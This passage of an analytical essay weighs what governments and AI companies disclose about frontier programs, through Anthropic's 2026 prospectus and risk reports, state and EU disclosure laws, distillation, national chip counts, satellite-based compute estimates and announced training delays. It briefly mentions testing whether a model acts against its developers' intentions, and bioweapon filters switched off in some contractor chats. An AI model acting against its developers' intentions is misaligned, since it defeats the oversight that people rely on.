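Smyth also noted that the United States had released no official information on the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet Union had still built one very quickly. The comparison with the atomic bomb is not quite fair, since by then the Soviet Union had an experienced weapons program. He added that by 1962 a delay of a few months, or even a year or two, no longer seemed very important. Officials in 1945 could not know that. By Smyth's account, they had to weigh public understanding against how quickly other countries might arm, and how much they worried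 about speed depended on how hostile they expected those countries to be.

In November 1945 Groves had Tolman assemble a committee of scientists, including Oppenheimer, to write the next set of rules. It sorted the project's information into three classes: release now, release at a date that depends on how likely and how near war is, and hold until the threat of atomic war recedes. The last class included production capacity and the stockpile of bombs. The committee saw good reasons for secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same secrecy would weaken the country disastrously over twenty. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Energy Department's OSTI, reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, but many outside scientists dismissed this output as insignificant.

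### Where the comparison with AI fails

Groves could release scientific principles because any reader who wanted a bomb still had to build the factories. A government that describes its AI program cannot rely on this. A rival with its own data centers and engineers already has the equivalent of Hanford's plutonium plant, and may need only a compact algorithmic insight. Groves's rule of releasing the physics and withholding the engineering could then protect the wrong facts, because the principle may be what the rival would gain most from learning.

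The production test is also too permissive for AI. It would allow the release of any discovery that fifteen competent scientists could make within a year, which probably includes many important algorithmic insights. A year's lead in algorithms can substitute for a large stock of chips, whereas in 1945 a year's lead on a laboratory result mattered little compared with the time it took to build a plant.

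The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown the world that an atomic bomb could work before Truman approved the report's release. But an AI laboratory may know for months that a technique works while its rivals are still guessing, so an official statement could itself reveal that important fact.

The deduction test applies better to AI programs, provided that the people using it have no inside knowledge. Groves, Tolman and Smyth all knew how the bomb worked, and it is hard for someone who knows an answer to judge whether an outsider could find it. A government could show a draft statement to capable engineers with no access to its program and ask them what they can infer. The Pennsylvania physicists did roughly this with the Smyth Report after it went on sale.

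## What companies already tell foreign governments

A government that asks outside engineers to test a draft statement needs to know what a rival's analysts have already read, which for AI is a great deal. In the United States, private companies build the most capable models, and they publish facts about themselves to attract investors, satisfy regulators and answer critics. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published an unusual amount in 2026. Suppose an analyst in a foreign ministry set out that autumn to describe the company using only public material.

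### The prospectus

The analyst could start with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a prospectus, so its figures are more trustworthy than those in a press release.

Anthropic filed on 26 October and soon added newer results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose to $16,956 million from $1,382 million a year earlier. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. An analyst could reasonably infer that Anthropic had run short of chips and was willing to pay a premium for more.

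Anthropic's contracts also show how much it plans to grow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites the amendment of 10 November for the $900.9 billion total, with $70.7 billion due within a year and about half the total due before the end of 2030. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main suppliers. SpaceX has also agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic runs its models on four makes of chip and has built its own software to divide the work among them. This tells a rival that such software is worth building without revealing how to write it.

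Converting dollars into chips is harder. Forlini puts Anthropic's spending on compute in the second quarter at $5.6 billion. Analysts often count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the total computing power of a mixed stock of AI chips. If one H100-equivalent rents for $2.50 an hour, $5.6 billion pays for about a million of them running all quarter. At $1.50 it pays for 1.7 million, and at $4 for 640,000. The analyst has to guess the price, and even a correct total would not show how many chips were used to train a new model and how many to serve customers.

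The analyst also couldn't locate most of the buildings from the prospectus alone, because other companies own them. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). To find the sites, the analyst would have to search the landlords' records or look at satellite images.

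Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter, reconstructed much of Anthropic's confidential prospectus from other sources while regulators were still reviewing the draft. Those sources included SpaceX's own filing, which had disclosed a compute contract with Anthropic worth a reported $1.25 billion a month. In September, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* that the draft itself had leaked. A company can't hide a fact that its supplier has to publish, and a government that releases its own figures has the same problem with its contractors.

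### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Chinese readers had both figures within days through *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written item on the finance portal 金融界. Neither figure is a good measure of progress, because an engineer can now produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

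Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, contains a better measure. Campbell (2026) reported the main result for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Fifty minutes later, IT之家 published *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report in Chinese that included the method and the sample size.

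Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work logs, chat messages and documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's involvement on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

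These figures indicate how far one company is from the intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja propose as the threshold for sabotage. The analyst could report that Anthropic had not reached that point but had covered a quarter of the distance in six months. The second finding would probably get more attention in the ministry. Anthropic's models did the grading, so the figures could be too high or too low, and a foreign government cannot repeat the measurement.

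Rijo quotes a new warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" its own policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Lawyers put warnings in a prospectus so that investors cannot later claim they were surprised, but an intelligence service that reads this one as a statement of national intent has a reason to speed up its own country's program.

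Two further sources help the analyst judge the pace. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the preceding period, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. In December Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's pretraining loss over time, in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so a falling curve means improvement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that laboratories rarely share such data and that loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write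 code. The curve shows a rival how fast the raw models improved but does not reveal the techniques responsible.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a long document that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly about how the model behaved in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions when the stakes are high. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so even the card for a less capable model helps readers estimate how capable the best one is.

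The company's risk reports go further because they cover models it has not released. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) led with the disclosure of a model stronger than any on sale. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest released model at the time, but is a smaller improvement than Mythos Preview was earlier that year. Anthropic intends to use Model 2 only internally.

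This is one of the most useful public facts for a rival worried that Anthropic has secretly pulled ahead, because it puts a rough limit on how far ahead the company could be of what its products show, though the rival must take Anthropic's word for it. Thieves can also learn from it what is worth stealing. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that internal models are the main target for Chinese intelligence, and warns that hackers might come to know more about them than American officials do.

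Anthropic removes passages that would help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Its technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full text and comment on the cuts. One of these reviewers, METR, saw five passages of the February report that the public did not, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The public version of the August report omits one incident entirely. Anthropic had asked Claude to review that report and published its criticisms, including that the report could have given an abstracted account of the incident and that "the public record is poorer for its absence", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Foreign readers therefore know that something informative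 happened, but can only guess what it was.

American legislators can't always get more either. In a follow-up letter about security incidents involving Anthropic's models, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered.

### What the law adds

Anthropic volunteered much of this, but the largest developers now have to publish some of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its fullest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. California's emergency services office also receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of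 the risks from models in internal use, and the public receives neither. Those summaries would cover a model like Model 2, so a company less forthcoming than Anthropic could tell California about such a model without telling anyone else.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian law. Large developers must publish their frameworks and report incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time with similar duties, and from 2028 it also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. The auditors work inside the company, so they can check claims that readers of the published framework have to take on trust.

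The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, most information goes to officials. Signatories record how they trained a model and how much compute they used, and give these records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the riskiest models also send the office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries of these only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out commercial secrets. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. A foreign government would therefore learn more from what California makes companies publish than from what the EU does, unless it obtained the confidential files in Brussels, which contain more than either.

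Lawyers for the companies see a risk in those files. *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency* (Suarez and Haie, 2025) points out that authorities can demand even source code, which a hack or a clerk's mistake could then expose. It also warns that several disclosures, each harmless alone, may reveal a secret when combined. The imaginary analyst combines details from Anthropic's contracts in the same way.

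All three American laws let developers black out trade secrets. Hattingh (2025) criticised the drafts for allowing this too freely in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. That includes testing procedures, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability. The drafts required developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as they could without revealing the secret, but officials had no set procedure for contesting one, and in California the attorney general could not even ask for the full text.

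Hattingh also worries that laws protecting every AI trade secret today may give companies a reasonable expectation of secrecy, which they could use to defeat stricter laws later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. He would bar trade-secret redactions of anything the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and let the state challenge any other redactions.

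His remedy would serve the American public better than it would reassure a rival government. A foreign government cannot tell a justified redaction from a convenient one, and it has little reason to accept an American attorney general's assurance. Publishing more of a testing procedure would let that government judge the tests, but in Hattingh's example a competitor can copy a new testing method from its premise alone.

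### Companies have become less open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a Stanford-led team, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how they are used. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Part of the fall comes from new, harder questions and newly added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But companies that appeared in both years also dropped sharply. Meta, for example, fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

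| Developer | Score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM is not competing at the frontier and has less to lose. Developers were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and what happens to their models after release. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish each model's training compute immediately, since they already know it. They have not done so, which suggests they think the number would either embarrass them or help competitors. It would help a rival by showing how much of a new model's improvement came from more chips and how much from better methods.

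### Copying a model by asking it questions

Customers of an AI company can learn things that its publications leave out. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability without its weights or training code. The Cipher Brief notes that DeepSeek openly used the technique on its own products, passing the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller and cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model normally breaks the competitor's terms of service.

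In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure is small for a company of its size and would fit an experiment better than a dependence on Claude.

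DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* article on R1, it acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but denied including them deliberately. Other critics replied that American developers were being hypocritical. Anthropic itself had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to the charge of hypocrisy, but not to how much the copying helps.

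Distillation tends to shorten the gap, though it doesn't reveal how the first developer produced the ability, and the copier still needs a good model of its own to start from. A government cannot prevent distillation by keeping its own statements vague, because the copier learns from a product on sale. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this to argue for slowing down, since Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal if American companies had weaker models.

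### What Chinese developers publish

An American analyst studying DeepSeek or Alibaba can examine the released weights of many of their models and read papers that describe the training in some detail. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 2.8 million hours of chip time for the final training run. The company assumed a rent of $2 an hour and put the cost at $5.6 million. American companies rarely publish equivalent figures for their best models.

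Chinese developers tend to publish less about dangerous abilities and how they guard against them. When the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and no Chinese company scored above a D. Companies get credit for publishing policies, so the grades partly measure how well a company fits American habits of disclosure. But the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025, and DeepSeek added detail about safety to its R1 paper after *Nature*'s reviewers asked for it.

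Each country's companies therefore tend to withhold what the other country's companies publish. Chinese papers can give away algorithmic insights, and DeepSeek's probably have. But downloadable weights are more useful than any American system card for a rival's second question, whether it can check the claim. A foreign laboratory can run its own tests on the model for as long as it likes, including tests the developer never thought of. The results apply only to the model the company chose to release, not to any it has trained since.

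### Where the public record stops

That gap affects both countries. Anthropic described Model 2 because its policy called for a risk report. Another company might keep a stronger model secret or tell only a regulator about it.

Disclosure rules reveal less about government programs. The state laws apply to developers with revenue above a threshold, which a military laboratory would not have, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security. A company may also supply a government with a modified model under a classified contract, and it need not disclose in its prospectus or a system card what the government does with the model. Anthropic's public record therefore covers only the most visible part of the American program. That part may well be the most advanced too, but nothing on the public record proves it.

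An official statement that repeated the public figures would reveal almost nothing new, so it would reassure almost nobody. By November 2026 the American government could have confirmed the size of Anthropic's contracts, the existence of Model 2 and the share of research that Claude leads, and a careful foreign reader would have learned only that the government did not dispute them. Confirmation has some value when companies may have exaggerated to impress investors. If officials had evidence that Claude led a much smaller share of the research than the public figure, saying so might reduce a rival's alarm, provided the rival believed them.

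A government could add more by vouching for facts that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic published how it split one week's compute between AI development and safety research, using its own measurements. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports of this kind, checked by outside auditors and ideally backed by governments, so that a company could show what share of its chips goes to building better AI. Such a report would address fears of a secret push to build better AI more directly than any contract total, and a percentage gives rivals little to copy.

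Only a government can state that it has no secret training run under way, or that the one it has is below a certain size. Company documents, even taken together, cannot establish this, so an official disclosure would add the most here. A rival would also have the least independent evidence to check it against.

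## Total computing power: what a national chip count shows

A secret training run still needs chips. A government that cannot prove it has no such run could declare how many AI chips the country has, which would put an upper limit on the size of any hidden run. China already publishes a national total for AI computing power. It reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, as 周 and 赵 reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. The government wants 9,800 by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). The United States publishes no such figure because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure, as The Star noted in *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

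To convert China's total into chips, an analyst has to know which number format it uses. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Xinhua's item does not give the format, but CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, gave the March total of 1,880 EFLOPS as 16-bit. China had about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if the September figure is also 16-bit, or 1.3 million if it is 8-bit. A declaration that omits the format can mislead a rival by a factor of two even if its numbers are true.

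Outside estimates agree closely with the official figures. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production to get about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The official total for March converts to 1.9 million. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from about 190,000 to 1.3 million.

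ChinaTalk then added roughly a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies can use remotely, many of them in Southeast Asia, for a total of 2.8 million (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million). A national total could mean the chips on a country's territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips they use, and for China these may differ by a million. ChinaTalk doubts that the remote chips could support large training runs because of communication delays, but a delay between Beijing and Malaysia would not slow training on chips housed together in Malaysia if only the finished model were sent back to China.

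### How outsiders count chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, estimates compute from sales and from buildings. For the sales estimate, its *AI Chip Owners* starts with the revenue of vendors such as Nvidia and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running, depending on how long installation takes. The sales method misses smuggled chips, and it shows who owns the chips but not who uses them, since owners may rent them out.

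Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate compute from buildings. Researchers find a site through news reports, permits or newly cleared land in satellite images. Backup generators, a substation and especially cooling equipment distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof, where researchers can count the fans and measure their diameter. A model fitted to hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas convert this into chips:

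IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overheads account for heat from other machinery and electricity that the servers and network use outside the AI chips. Researchers usually have to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

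At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Researchers first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

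Even a correct power figure can mislead if the analyst assumes the wrong chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents for Google's site. Google's site has about 75% more compute per megawatt, so an analyst who assumed that Huawei's chips were as efficient would overestimate Horinger's computing power by that much.

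These methods miss many chips. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing, and a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Intelligence agencies have better images and can recruit informants. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as only a supplement to methods such as monitoring devices in data centers, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for hidden data centers, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

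A rival can therefore detect a declaration that is far too low, because the visible sites alone would hold more chips than the declared total, but it cannot confirm from outside that a plausible declaration is complete.

### The largest run that a million chips could complete

Suppose a state declares one million H100-equivalents. Its rival assumes that each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the 16-bit peak of an H100. It also assumes that a training run would achieve 40% of this peak, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and that the run would last 90 days:

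10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about 30 times the threshold in California's SB 53. A million H100-equivalents is no longer a large stock for a major power. Epoch AI's *Data centers* attributes 1.1 million to a single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

| Assumption changed | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% utilisation | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
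| 60% utilisation | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 180 days | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Half the chips serve users | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2.6 million chips | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |

The first row is an upper bound only if its assumptions hold. A cautious rival would assume perfect utilisation, 8-bit arithmetic and a 180-day run, which give 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the first row's figure. The rival also can't dismiss small data centers. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on the same model, could combine sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each into one large run.

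### Why the same chips can do more every year

Better methods get more capability out of each operation, so a limit on a program's total arithmetic does not set a fixed limit on its capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate for 2012 to 2023 at which the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. If that rate continues, two years from now a million chips will do what would take eight million today.

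Newer estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. At that rate, a million chips two years from now would be equivalent to 4 to 36 million today. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho says he thinks the rate is several times a year and possibly ten or more. He warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. He also suspects that most of the gain may come from better training data, with new algorithms contributing less than people assume.

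The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper finds that the least compute needed to reach a given capability has halved every two months. This result depends on subjective weights for different capability levels. It also describes how quickly the compute needed to match what others have already done falls, so it should not be used to predict how fast the leader will advance. But a state that trails could become much more capable without adding chips.

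Gains from better algorithms also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, but finds a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore overstate what a small hidden cluster could gain, though this matters little for a state with a million chips, which could carry out large runs.

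The estimates above mostly rely on models from before 2026, when progress seems to have sped up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 models and acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

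Loss falls when a developer uses more chips or improves its methods, so the curve does not measure efficiency alone. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the jump largely to two years of research producing results at once, and to OpenAI scaling up pretraining after previously failing to. Publishing the compute behind each model would help show how much of the jump came from added chips.

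Even at the eight-month halving rate, a chip count goes out of date quickly. China's declared stock grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September. If its developers' methods also improved at that rate, becoming 2.8 times as efficient over the year, the country could do about seven times as much as a year earlier. A rival reassured by one year's total would need a new count within months.

### What one cost figure revealed about DeepSeek

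DeepSeek, for example, published the compute used for its V3 model, released in December 2024. Its $5.6 million cost figure was based on 2.8 million chip hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

Outsiders could check whether the hours were plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the 2.66 million hours that DeepSeek reported for pretraining could have supplied about 9.5 × 10²⁴. The run therefore achieved about 35% of the peak. That is an ordinary rate, so the reported hours gave no reason to suspect that DeepSeek had hidden most of the chips used in the final run.

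The hours revealed much more when combined with a test score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, DeepSeek reported 88.5% for V3 and 88.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had used about 30.8 million H100 hours to train its model, so DeepSeek had matched the score with about one-eleventh of the chip time. One exam is a narrow basis for comparison, but V3 also did well on other tests, and anyone could download the weights and test it themselves.

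Critics objected that the $5.6 million left out the cost of earlier experiments. DeepSeek had said so itself, but many people repeated the number without the caveat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost roughly matched the usual yearly decline. He concluded that export controls on chips mattered more than ever.

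For judging leakage, the $5.6 million cost of V3's final run is more relevant than the full cost of development, which includes failed experiments. A rival that already has the recipe pays only for the final run, and DeepSeek had published much of the recipe.

Investors paid little attention until DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and its app became popular in the United States. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and said the company would bring forward some releases, which was a small acceleration. Within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025. They were probably going to spend heavily anyway, but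 the disclosure did not persuade them to slow down.

### A national total, a figure per site, or a split by use

Revealing a national total is much safer than DeepSeek's disclosure because it does not show how many chips went into any particular model. It addresses the fear that a state has a hidden stock large enough to leap ahead. It does not give a rival a method to copy or a building to attack, and the rival can already estimate most of the total from chip sales. But the rival cannot rule out undeclared chips without more access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips in data centers and install cameras to make sure that none leave, which would need no new technology.

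Whether a declared total reassures a rival also depends on which country declares it. China's figure might calm an American official who had feared a larger one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, and its middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, and it leaves out most other American companies. An American declaration would confirm a large lead, so it might encourage China to build faster.

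A chip count for each site would be easier to check than a national total, because the rival could compare each count with the cooling equipment at that site. To hide chips, the state would have to leave out a whole building or understate the count for one that satellites can see. But the list would also show saboteurs which sites are the most valuable targets. Sharing it with the rival government in confidence would keep it from terrorists, but that government is the most likely attacker.

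This objection is weaker for the largest sites, because Epoch AI already publishes their locations, estimated power and likely chips. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* reports which buildings at Horinger are operating, based partly on coloured streaks that moving fans left in an image from August 2026. An official list could still expose small sites and confirm who uses each building. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind only as a speculative user of the Omaha site.

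Regional totals would be a reasonable compromise. China has already disclosed that eight national hubs hold more than 80% of its capacity, according to CGTN. A rival could compare each region's total with satellite images without learning how the state ranks its buildings. However, a rival that knew the capacity of all but one site in a region could calculate the remaining site's capacity by subtraction.

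The split between developing models and serving users is most relevant to the fear of a secret push for better AI. OpenAI disclosed that its data center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A state with a similar split would have far fewer chips available for a single training run than it has in total.

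The split is also the hardest of the three figures to check, because chips can quickly switch from serving users to training models. Some training also resembles serving, because a model learning by trial and error has to generate many answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make running a model of a given ability about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, if demand stayed flat, a state could move two-thirds of its serving chips to training within a year without its customers noticing.

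Scher and Thiergart propose wiring chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry text to users but would be too slow for efficient large-scale training. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing the code or the weights. Tamper-resistant chips could provide further evidence, if engineers can make them secure enough.

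Breaking down compute by project would reveal more than a national total. If a state reported the compute used for each project and then released the resulting model, a rival could compare the compute with the model's test scores, as analysts did with V3, and work out how efficient the state's methods were. Reporting a single percentage for all research and training would ease much of the same fear without allowing that comparison.

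## The timing of training runs: advance notice and announced delays

A count of chips shows how large a training run a program could do, but not whether it has started one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that more than 100 staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work.

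Amodei also announced that whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. He called this an experiment and proposed that American law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish academic who wants development to stop altogether, called the 14-day promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

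### How much a six-week delay slows a program

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, put both measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models during the delay, so the January run will probably use better methods than a November run would have.

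The 14-day wait has a larger effect, though it sounds smaller, because it applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures depend on one group's assumptions, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are.

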